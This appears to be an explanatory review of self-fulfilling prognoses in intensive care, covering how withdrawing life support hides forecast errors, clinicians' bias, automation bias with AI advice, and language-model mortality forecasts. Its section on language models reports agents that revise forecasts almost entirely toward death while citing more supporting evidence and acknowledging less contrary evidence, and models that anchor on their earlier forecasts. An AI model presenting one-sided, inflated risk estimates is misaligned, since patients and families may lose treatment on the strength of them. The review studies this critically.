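# Self-fulfilling predictions when AI forecasts justify irreversible interventions

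## How a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast leads people to act in a way that causes the predicted outcome or makes it more likely. Sociologists have described this pattern in bank runs, classrooms and race relations. In medicine, it is a particular problem in intensive care, where doctors predict whether an unconscious patient will recover and then decide with the family whether to keep treating, based partly on that prediction. Researchers are now training machine-learning models to make the same predictions. Whether a person or a model makes the forecast, acting on it can prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong.

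*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an invented patient, Hans, who has a cardiac arrest at 62. Doctors resuscitate him, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Over the next few days, tests point to severe brain damage, and his doctors expect that he would have a very poor quality of life if he ever woke. They and his family agree on withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST), which means stopping ventilation or other support that keeps a patient alive. Hans dies. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the tests had misled his doctors, Hans would still have died after WLST and his chart would look the same, so no one could tell from it that the prediction was wrong.

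An over-optimistic forecast is easier to catch. If the doctors had predicted that Hans would recover and had continued treatment, they would have seen their mistake when he didn't. Mertens and colleagues call such an observation an error signal. An over-pessimistic forecast produces no error signal when treatment is then withdrawn. Clinicians therefore see the distressing results of over-optimistic forecasts but not usually those of over-pessimistic ones, which may make their later forecasts more pessimistic. Occasionally an over-pessimistic forecast is exposed by accident. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a scoping review, cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients survived and recovered well.

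### From forecast to record

A forecast leads to an action, the action to an outcome, and the outcome to a record. The forecast has no effect until someone trusts it enough to act on it, and King and Mertens (2023) note in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that this trust may have little to do with evidence. People may defer to the forecaster's reputation, have no other forecast available, or follow a procedure that requires them to use the forecast.

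A forecast can also change the recorded outcome without changing the actual one. When software predicts a high crime rate in a district and police send extra patrols there, officers record more crime, though the amount of crime may not have changed. In the coma case, the record correctly shows that the patient died, but it misleads if somebody later treats the death as proof that the patient could not have lived.

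Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misreading part of the definition, in which people see their belief borne out and assume it was true from the start. Biggs distinguishes a belief that created its own confirmation from one that merely matched the facts by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For Hans, this means asking about his counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to him under the action that was not taken. His death is compatible with both of the cases that Mertens and colleagues distinguish. They call the forecast transformative if he would have recovered with continued care, and operative if he would have done badly anyway, because it then determined how he came to a poor outcome but not whether he did.

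### Causing, preventing and hiding the outcome

Withdrawing treatment causes the outcome that the forecast predicted, but other actions can prevent it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a model that flags patients likely to return to the hospital soon after discharge. Staff arrange follow-up care for these patients, some of them stay well at home, and their forecasts look like false alarms. Self-defeating forecasts make a model harder to audit because effective treatment makes the model look inaccurate, as the review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) points out. Computer scientists study both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts as performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they predict.

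Successful treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model gave people with asthma a low risk because past patients with asthma had often received intensive hospital care and done well as a result. Sending them home because of this score would have taken away the care that made the score low. Any forecast built from past records assumes a treatment policy, which is the rule, written or not, that decides who gets which treatment. In this case, users could not have learned of that assumption from the score.

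An action may instead hide the outcome. A bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Such data have selective labels, meaning that they contain the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve. The effect depends on the action as much as on the forecast. If the bank lends to the same applicant at a higher interest rate, the larger payments may cause the predicted default.

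Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) brings about the predicted death and conceals whether the patient would have recovered. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients treated at one American medical center after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. The outcome of continued care was observable for 1,026 of them, but withdrawal made it unknowable for the other 1,650 (62%). If a researcher records those 1,650 patients as failures to recover, rather than as missing values, the forecasts look confirmed.

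### What irreversibility adds

People can correct many self-fulfilling forecasts. A teacher who underrates a student can set harder work next term and see how the student does. But once doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient, they cannot reverse a mistake or learn whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, and collecting more data about that patient would not help. Schoeffer and colleagues introduced the term label indeterminacy for such unknowable outcomes.

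Doctors can still learn about groups of patients if they keep treating some who resemble Hans, but they get less evidence as withdrawal becomes routine. Mertens and colleagues observe that a diagnosis of brain death almost always leads to withdrawal, so doctors can almost never catch a mistaken one. Forecasts can also go out of date without anyone noticing. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, warn that choices that were correct when doctors made them may become self-fulfilling as medicine progresses. If every patient with a particular sign of brain damage dies after withdrawal, doctors cannot discover that a new therapy could have saved a few of them.

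### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how withdrawing care affects the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose doctors assess 1,000 comatose patients and forecast that 400 of them will not recover. With continued care, 32 of those 400 (8%) would recover. The doctors keep treating the other 600, and 300 of these recover.

In coma prognosis, a "positive" test result predicts a poor outcome. The false positive rate is the share of patients with a good outcome for whom the test predicted a poor one. If the hospital treats everybody, 332 patients recover, and the forecast was wrong about 32 of them, so the false positive rate is 9.6%. (The 8% figure is the share of pessimistic forecasts that were wrong.) If the hospital withdraws care from all 400 patients with pessimistic forecasts, those 32 no longer recover. The other 300 still do, but none of them had a pessimistic forecast,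 so the measured false positive rate is 0 of 300.

Continuing treatment for a few patients does not correct the measurement. If one family in ten insists on continued treatment, and these 40 patients are typical of the 400, about three of them recover. The measured rate is then 3 of 303, or 1%, still far below 9.6%.

Three other measures need probability forecasts. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, with ties counting as half. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 8% of patients with a predicted 8% chance of recovery should recover. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and lower is better. Suppose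 one model gives the 400 patients an 8% chance of recovery, which is correct under continued care, and another gives them no chance. Both give the remaining 600 a 50% chance.

| Measure | Everyone treated | Care withdrawn from the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 332 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 9.6% | 0% |
| AUC (same for both models) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Recovery observed among the 400 | 8% | 0% |
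| Brier score, model predicting 8% | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| Brier score, model predicting 0% | 0.182 | 0.150 |

Withdrawal leads to 32 more deaths, yet the false positive rate, the AUC and both Brier scores all improve. When everyone is treated, the model that predicts an 8% chance of recovery is well calibrated and has the better Brier score. After withdrawal, the model that predicts no chance of recovery is perfectly calibrated and scores better, so a hospital choosing on this evidence would pick the wrong model. The rise in AUC is not peculiar to this example. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) derives general conditions under which a harmful policy leaves the AUC unchanged or higher.

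Real data that come close to the "everyone treated" column are scarce. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome at twelve months, including some whose early tests had pointed to a poor one. Within the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor prognosis, and 2 of 19 had shown the most ominous class of brain-wave pattern. Repeating the reflex test helped, since by the last measurement within 14 days only 1 of 33 patients who later did well still lacked the reflexes. No patient with two or more bad signs in those 14 days did well. That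 is reassuring for doctors who combine tests, but with at most 33 good outcomes, a true false positive rate of several percent could still have produced the zero. The study also excluded 39 patients whose care had ended early. Their test results resembled those of patients who did badly, so a large hidden error is less likely but still possible.

### From Merton's bank to the intensive care unit

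The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton's paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton observed that a public prediction about human affairs becomes part of the situation it describes, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. He called the result a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumor can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right. In a footnote, he used the term "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, now called a self-defeating forecast.

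Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, did break strikes. Where unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The change of policy showed that the belief had been self-fulfilling, because the workers were still there to behave differently. A later change of policy can't test a forecast in this way for patients who have already died after treatment was withdrawn.

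Nicholas Christakis, in *Prognostication and Bioethics*, described how much doctors dread making prognoses and examined their belief that a prediction can fulfill itself. Wilkinson (2009), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care*, adapted the concept to decisions about life support. He dropped Merton's condition that the prediction must start out false, because a critically ill patient may well die whatever anyone predicts, and nobody can know in advance whether the prediction is false. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that independently raises the probability of the predicted outcome. He imagines patients with a 1% chance of survival if intensive care continues. If only one family in ten asks to continue, survival in the group falls to 0.1%, and anyone who later looks up the survival rate for such patients will find one-tenth of the rate that treating all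 of them would have given.

Wilkinson mainly argues that the true figure is extremely hard to recover. Researchers studying a new test can withhold its results from the treating doctors, though they did so in only 6 of 17 studies in one review he cites and 11 of 25 in another. Even when they do, the doctors still withdraw treatment for other reasons. If the new test tends to agree with the older signs that guide those decisions, it will appear to predict deaths that the older signs helped to bring about. Never withdrawing treatment, or withdrawing it at random, would reveal the true figure, but where doctors already have evidence that most such patients die, either approach would prolong many deaths and override families' wishes. Records of the first patients with a condition, from before doctors became pessimistic about it, describe treatments that have since changed. Statistical adjustment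 can't account for what doctors notice but cannot quantify.

Patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast may be younger or fitter than the rest, and doctors may quietly limit their care in other ways, for instance by agreeing with the family not to resuscitate after another cardiac arrest. Wilkinson still considers these patients extremely important to study and recommends reporting their outcomes separately. In the worked example, the study would report 3 recoveries among 40 patients, which is close to the true 8%, instead of only counting them within a false positive rate of 1%.

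Wilkinson still thinks doctors and families may reasonably choose to withdraw treatment under uncertainty. But a family deciding whether to continue needs to know the chance of survival if all support continues, and the available figure is often the chance of survival among patients whose treatment was limited. Wilkinson asks doctors to make clear which of the two they are quoting.

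## How doctors' overconfidence and AI advice turn forecasts into decisions

In the United States, withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest. It happens to 40–80% of comatose survivors, according to the *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, and probably follows a forecast of poor recovery.

How many of these patients might have recovered depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how closely decisions follow them. Most research on doctors' forecasts concerns their accuracy. To measure how much a forecast changes a decision, researchers need to control which forecast a clinician sees, as one group did in an experiment with AI advice.

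A single accuracy figure can combine several faults in a doctor's forecasts. A pessimistic doctor gives chances of survival that are too low on average. An overconfident doctor is surer of a forecast, gloomy or hopeful, than their record justifies. A doctor who ranks patients poorly gives some who will die better odds than some who will live. A doctor who took 20 percentage points off every patient's true chance of survival would be badly pessimistic but still rank them perfectly. If a hospital withdraws treatment below some chance of survival, too many patients will fall below that threshold when doctors are pessimistic, and the wrong ones will when doctors rank patients poorly. Overconfidence can make doctors less willing to wait for another test.

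### Forecasts in intensive care

Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, found that clinicians ranked patients well by their chance of survival but markedly underestimated those chances. They enrolled 961 patients who had recently started mechanical ventilation at five centers in Austria, France and Switzerland. A nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician each rated every patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also built statistical models from 62 objective measurements, such as age, diagnoses and blood markers.

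Within 28 days, 252 patients (26%) died. The AUC was 0.78 for junior doctors, 0.75 for attending physicians and 0.74 for nurses. Models that combined all the objective measurements reached 0.67 to 0.72, and SAPS II, a standard severity score, reached 0.71. So the staff ranked patients at least as well as the models. But when they put the chance of survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. For example, roughly half of the patients they gave a 30% chance survived. Doctors and nurses made this error to a similar degree, and it appeared across centers, age groups, and medical and surgical patients.

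The error therefore affected the patients for whom doctors are most likely to consider withdrawal. Boeck and colleagues suggest checking a pessimistic estimate against an objective score. Among patients whom the staff rated alike, those with a low SAPS II risk survived significantly more often than those with a high risk. So a disagreement between the doctor's estimate and the score is a reason to treat the forecast as uncertain.

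Doctors in São Paulo did not show this pessimism. For *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) asked doctors and relatives how likely 118 intensive care patients were to survive. Of these patients, 45 later died in the hospital. Residents, fellows and senior physicians all had an AUC of about 0.8, and their probabilities were well calibrated, though the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate bias. The relatives did much worse, with an AUC of 0.63, and many were certain that the patient would survive. Since doctors usually discuss withdrawal with the family, a hopeful relative may delay it when the doctor expects the patient to die. Carneiro and colleagues emphasize the opposite risk, that misplaced hope leads to conflict and to invasive treatment that does no good.

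In Shanghai, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ICU staff whether each of 312 patients would be alive on day 28 (*Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*). The doctors were right in 90.1% of 2,155 forecasts, but only 15.1% of the patients died, so a doctor who predicted survival for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. Among sicker patients, the doctors' accuracy fell to about 78%. And yes-or-no answers can't show whether a doctor's probabilities are too low.

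The nurses in Shanghai were right only 64.4% of the time, which is worse than if they had predicted survival for every patient. If they made about the same number of forecasts for each patient, missed deaths account for at most 15 points of their 36% error rate, and they wrongly predicted death in at least a fifth of their forecasts. Only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, and most of those 15 had worked in intensive care for less than five years.

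Doctors' accuracy also depends on which outcome they are predicting. In *Predictive accuracy of physicians' estimates of outcome after severe stroke*, doctors expected 15 of 60 patients to die within six months, and 14 of them did. Of the 30 patients who survived, doctors had expected only one to die, a false positive rate of 3%. They did worse at predicting disability. Of the ten patients who regained good function, doctors had predicted a poor result for three, a false positive rate of 30%, although with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 65%. This difference matters because doctors often withdraw treatment from patients who could survive but whom they expect to be severely disabled, as in Hans's case.

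### Confidence and accuracy

Oncologists in one study were no more accurate when they felt more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to which forecasts to act on and which to wait on. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), one of eight South Korean oncologists estimated each of 200 patients' survival in weeks and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100%. An estimate counted as accurate if it was off by no more than a third of the actual survival time. 33.5% of the estimates were accurate, 43.5% were too short and 23% were too long. Oncologists who were 70–100% confident were accurate 31.4% of the time, compared with 35.1% for those who were 40–60% confident, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

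The same data show how ranking and pessimism can vary with the time span. The oncologists' estimates implied 35 deaths within 12 weeks, and 37 patients died, so the estimates were not pessimistic on average. But only 19 of the 35 patients they expected to die did so in that time. Over 48 weeks, the estimates implied 170 deaths, and 128 patients died. Some of that excess arose because the study admitted only patients whose oncologist expected them to live less than a year. It could therefore include patients who outlived their forecast, but not those whose oncologist had mistakenly expected them to live, for example, two years.

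After cardiac arrest, by contrast, the recorded errors were mostly too optimistic. For *Are providers overconfident in predicting outcome after cardiac arrest?*, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) showed 65 critical care and neurology providers case descriptions based on real data from 62 patients. The providers made 470 assessments, predicting survival to discharge correctly in 66% of them and the patient's level of function in 74%. Their median confidence was 80 out of 100 for both. Of their wrong predictions about survival, 90% were that the patient would live, and 94% of their errors about function were also too optimistic.

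Confidence explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy for predictions of survival and 18% for predictions of function. Accuracy also varied greatly between providers. Steinberg and colleagues measured this with the median odds ratio, which compares the odds that two randomly chosen providers will be right about similar patients. For function, the better provider's odds were typically more than five times the other's. A family's decision may therefore depend a good deal on which doctor is on duty.

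Detsky and colleagues followed intensive care patients for six months and found, unlike some other studies, that the accuracy of doctors' and nurses' predictions varied with their confidence (Medical Xpress, *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for survival, functional outcomes*, 2017). They measured how well staff distinguished between patients who would have different outcomes but did not assess calibration, so a confident forecast could rank a patient correctly and still be too pessimistic.

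Poor feedback is a likely reason why clinicians' confidence doesn't match their accuracy. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) reviewed 16 articles and identified a lack of unbiased feedback as one of the main causes of biased decisions. One study it cites found that experienced critical care nurses were overconfident about spotting patients in danger, while nursing students were underconfident. In Shanghai and São Paulo, senior doctors forecast no better than junior ones. We would expect this if doctors rarely get the chance to discover their mistakes, but it could also mean that they learn most of what they can early on.

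Awanzo and Thompson also describe the problem at the level of a whole hospital, where it can occur without any individual doctor being overconfident. Some hospitals limit treatment for babies born at 24 weeks of pregnancy because few survive. The limits lower survival further, and the hospitals can then cite the low survival rate to defend the policy.

### Why hospice studies find optimism

The best-known research on doctors' forecasts suggests that they are too optimistic. Christakis and Lamont studied patients whom doctors had referred to hospice care. Only 20% of the doctors' survival estimates were accurate by the one-third standard that Kim and colleagues used. Another 63% were too optimistic, and doctors overestimated survival about fivefold on average, according to *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning*. Lamont and Christakis's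 review of several hospice studies for CancerNetwork found that doctors always overestimated survival, but by a smaller factor of about two. The American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet gives a factor of three and notes that most of the data come from patients already receiving palliative care.

That choice of patients probably explains much of the conflict with Boeck and colleagues. If a patient has three weeks to live, a doctor can underestimate by three weeks at most but can overestimate by months. Zhong and Lynn, commenting on the review for CancerNetwork, pointed to a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients in which doctors were quite accurate. When those doctors differed substantially from a statistical model, they were as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Zhong and Lynn suggested that doctors may be better at predicting whether a patient will be alive on a certain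 date than how long the patient has left.

The hospice findings don't show that doctors are too hopeful about patients on life support. Hospice patients have generally stopped treatment meant to prolong their lives, so their survival times can't show whether anyone stopped it too early.

### Deaths that count in the forecast's favor

Studies of forecast accuracy compare forecasts with patients' outcomes, which depend partly on treatment decisions. Suppose doctors give 100 ventilated patients a 20% chance of survival, and 40 of them live. If all 100 received full treatment, the doctors were 20 points too pessimistic, the gap that Boeck and colleagues observed. But suppose the doctors withdrew treatment from 25 patients who were no sicker than the rest, and all 25 died. The 40 survivors then came from the other 75, so the chance of survival with continued treatment was 53%, and the doctors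 were 33 points too pessimistic.

More generally, if doctors withdraw treatment from a share *w* of patients, and those patients are typical of the group, then

chance of survival with continued treatment = observed survival ÷ (1 − *w*).

If the 25 patients would have died anyway, the true figure stays at 40%. They were probably sicker than average but not all beyond saving, so the true figure would be between 40% and 53%. Since withdrawing life support does not save patients who would have died with it, the observed gap is a minimum. Boeck and colleagues left treatment decisions to the treating doctors, so the 20-point gap they found may understate doctors' pessimism.

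This reasoning holds only if the doctors were forecasting survival with continued treatment. Boeck and colleagues asked for the chance of surviving 28 days but didn't specify what treatment to assume. A doctor who already expected to withdraw treatment might have marked 5% for a patient who would have had a 30% chance with full support. The doctor would then partly be predicting their own decision. Wilkinson asks doctors to clear up the same ambiguity when they quote a survival rate to a family.

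Withdrawal can also make hopeful forecasts look worse than they were. The providers in Steinberg and colleagues' study read case descriptions and had no influence on the patients' care. If a provider predicted survival and the treating doctors withdrew life support, the death counted as an optimistic error, even if the patient would have lived with continued treatment. Of the 62 patients, 49 died, so this could account for many of the errors. The study shows that the providers often failed to predict what would happen in the hospital, but not that they overestimated the patients' capacity to recover. That capacity is hard to establish afterwards. Even the experts who reviewed deaths after withdrawal for Elmer and colleagues' *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* disagreed about it.

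### What clinicians do with AI advice

People sometimes follow automated advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. A common proposal, called selective prediction or abstention, is to have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those cases to the clinician. Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI.

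In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment for each. Clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, they had access to a model that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. In three of those six cases, the researchers had identified at least one of the model's predictions as potentially harmful.

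The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the software hid all the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition when this message appeared, and that they should judge for themselves. Because the researchers already knew the diagnoses, their filter caught every wrong prediction, which no filter in a real hospital could do.

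The results below cover only the conditions for which the filter marked the model's prediction as potentially harmful. A false negative here is a needed treatment that the clinician left out, and a false positive is a treatment the patient didn't need.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
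| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the inaccurate predictions cut the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians still left out 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to other conditions. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. Nobody's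 health depended on the clinicians' answers. All the clinicians also did the cases without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors.

A clinician who withholds antibiotics today can often start them tomorrow, so these decisions are less final than withdrawing life support. Still, the experiment is the clearest measure here of how far a forecast can move a treatment decision. It also suggests that a hospital should test how doctors respond when its software abstains before relying on abstention as a safeguard.

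### Language models that forecast death

Researchers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to forecast death in intensive care. The models can rank patients well. A model trained for the task in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) beat the severity score SAPS II by 3 percentage points on the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for when patients die. The probabilities are less dependable. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* compared language models with APACHE II, another severity score, and concluded that the models' calibration needs to improve before hospitals use them.

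A study from Taiwan shows how much better a model can be at ranking patients by risk than at estimating their probabilities of death. For *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked the chatbot model GPT-5.3 Instant to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each of 435 intensive care patients with a brain hemorrhage would die in the hospital. They gave it 18 facts about each patient, including pupil reactions and level of consciousness. Its AUC was 0.87, not far below the 0.91 of a conventional machine-learning model trained on patients from the same hospitals.

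Of the 435 patients, 86 died. If a doctor had treated any score of 50% or more as a prediction of death, the language model would have correctly predicted 83 of those deaths but also predicted death for about 154 of the 349 survivors. The conventional model would have predicted death for only 17 survivors but missed 36 deaths. The cutoff that best separated survivors from the dead was 16% for the conventional model and between 74% and 88% for the language model, depending on its instructions. The researchers treated the language model's numbers as relative scores and did not formally test their calibration, but a doctor or relative who reads "60%" on a screen is likely to take it as a probability.

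The prompt also mattered. When the researchers included example patients, all of whom had died, the model predicted death for about 216 survivors. When they asked it to reason step by step without examples, that number fell to about 122, but the model missed nine deaths instead of three. So a hospital could make its forecasts more pessimistic by changing a few lines of the prompt, with hardly any change in the AUC.

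Having language models review and revise their forecasts does not necessarily improve them. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a medRxiv preprint in which several language-model agents reviewed and revised forecasts of death. The researchers ran the system on 1,607 patient records from each of two intensive care databases. Average predicted risk rose by 8 percentage points in one database and 5 in the other. Of the 761 revisions that switched a prediction between survival and death, 757 switched it to death. The AUC did not clearly improve. After revision, the agents cited more evidence for their conclusions and less often acknowledged evidence against them.

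These figures show that revision made the forecasts more pessimistic. Whether it made them too pessimistic depends on how many patients died, which Yesil does not report. The original scores could have been too low, in which case raising them could have been a correction. The AUC can't show whether the revised forecasts were too pessimistic either, because adding the same amount to every patient's risk leaves the ranking unchanged.

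*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) looks more closely at how a model's earlier forecast affects its next one. The researchers gave models the records of 2,000 intensive care patients and asked for each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, rather than of dying. When their main model could see its previous forecast, its new estimates were on average 9.5 points higher than when it assessed the same patients without it. Seeing the earlier forecast increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.

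The researchers then changed only the earlier forecast and kept the patient's current data the same. Raising the forecast from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. In another experiment, they altered the patient's breathing measurements. A strong deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26, partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. After they adjusted for this, moderate or strong deterioration still changed the estimate more than equivalent improvement did, but subtle improvement changed it slightly more than subtle deterioration.

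Instructions to consider the evidence first, or to avoid relying on the earlier answer, did not fix the problem. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that accepted a revision only when the patient's breathing measurements supported it, which left fewer but more reliable revisions. The main model was small and barely better than chance at this task, with an AUC of 0.545. All eight models they tested made larger errors on average when given their earlier forecasts, but all were open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

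Both revision studies used past records, so no doctor acted on the forecasts. In practice, doctors assess a comatose patient repeatedly over several days, and two forecasts of a poor outcome look like stronger grounds for withdrawing life support than one. If the first forecast was part of the input for the second, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A hospital could avoid this by leaving earlier scores out of the model's input.

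## What might have happened to patients who died after care was withdrawn

Researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened to patients like Hans if treatment had continued, mainly in two ways. One is to show a patient's records to experts and ask how likely he was to recover. The other is to follow patients with similar injuries whose treatment did continue, often in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support.

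Experts can review the full charts of the patients who died and estimate what would have happened if care had continued. But these estimates are opinions, and the experts learned to forecast in hospitals where withdrawing care kept them from finding out when they had been too pessimistic. Studies of patients whose care was not withdrawn provide real outcomes, but those patients may have had milder injuries or received different care.

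### What 38 experts thought

For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive when they arrived at a Pittsburgh hospital after resuscitation. Of these, 620 woke up and left the hospital alive, while 340 became brain-dead or left still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, and nobody knows how many of them could have recovered. The share of all patients who would have had a good outcome with continued treatment could be anywhere from 26%, if none of those 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have. That range is too wide to help a doctor or a family, so the researchers asked experts to narrow it.

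Only 867 of the 1,431 uncertain deaths directly followed a decision to withdraw treatment because doctors expected a poor neurological recovery. The other 564, about four in ten, died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis, but some of these patients would probably have died whatever their doctors did.

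The 38 experts came from several countries and had treated many such patients, published on the subject or led large trials. They met by video in groups of three or four, reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and brain-wave recordings, and could ask for more information. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven levels, from no chance to more than 50%.

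| Chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | Every expert put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The median estimate was below 1%, so the paper's main result is a poor guide to how many patients would have recovered. That result, 63.8%, is the share of patients for whom at least one expert saw some chance of recovery. Counting each estimate as the highest of the three thresholds it reached gives a rough minimum. By this count, at least 6 of the 1,431 patients would have recovered if the most pessimistic expert on each case was right, and at least 37 if the most hopeful was. The true totals could be much higher, because this method counts an estimate of "more than 50%" as only 10%.

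The "at least one expert" rule also makes the result depend on the size of the panel. Suppose each expert gave a 1% chance of recovery or better to a random 30% of cases. At least one of three experts would then see a chance of recovery in 66% of cases, and at least one of ten would in 97%. But the real experts' estimates were not random. All three gave a 1% chance or better in 15.9% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected if they had chosen cases at random.

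The experts also typically chose the same level when they reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, without being told the cases were repeats. They disagreed with each other much more. In 45.7% of cases, the most hopeful and most pessimistic experts were at least two levels apart. Elmer and colleagues would like to use such estimates in prognostic models, but they warn that an average may mean little if experts reason in fundamentally different ways.

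The experts knew that the patients had died and how, which may have made recovery seem less likely. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders. Local practice may have influenced them, or the outsiders may have been less sure about unfamiliar care.

To check whether the experts could recognize patients who would recover, the researchers included 30 who had recovered and hid their outcomes. The median estimate for these patients was the highest level, and no expert put any of them below the 25–50% level. But the experts saw information from the whole hospital stay, and half of the patients with good outcomes in the study had woken within 47 hours of their cardiac arrest. Many of the 30 had therefore probably already shown signs of recovery. For patients who have died, nobody can check whether about 3 in 100 of those given a 3% chance would have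 recovered if care had continued.

### German patients whose treatment continued

Goetze and colleagues followed 101 patients in Germany. After a year, 33 (32.7%) had a good outcome, defined as moderate disability at worst. Another 25 were alive with more severe disabilities, and 43 had died.

Repeating the reflex tests and brain-wave recordings removed many false alarms, meaning bad signs in patients who later did well. For the most ominous brain-wave patterns, the false positive rate was 10% if the researchers used each patient's first recording within 14 days, and zero if they used the last.

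The finding that nobody with two or more bad signs did well also depends on using each patient's last test results within 14 days. One patient who later recovered had both absent reflexes and an ominous brain-wave pattern in the first week, but neither sign by the second. Doctors often withdraw treatment three to ten days after a cardiac arrest, so they may have to decide before the tests are most accurate.

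Most of the patients had too few bad signs for a confident forecast. Of the 86 who had at least two different tests in the first week, 53 had no bad signs, yet 29 of those 53 did badly. A bedside scale of responsiveness, which runs from 0 to 23, helped tell these patients apart. Their first scores were uninformative, but over two weeks the median best score was 17 among patients who later did well and 4 among those who did not. Doctors can get these later scores only by continuing treatment and watching.

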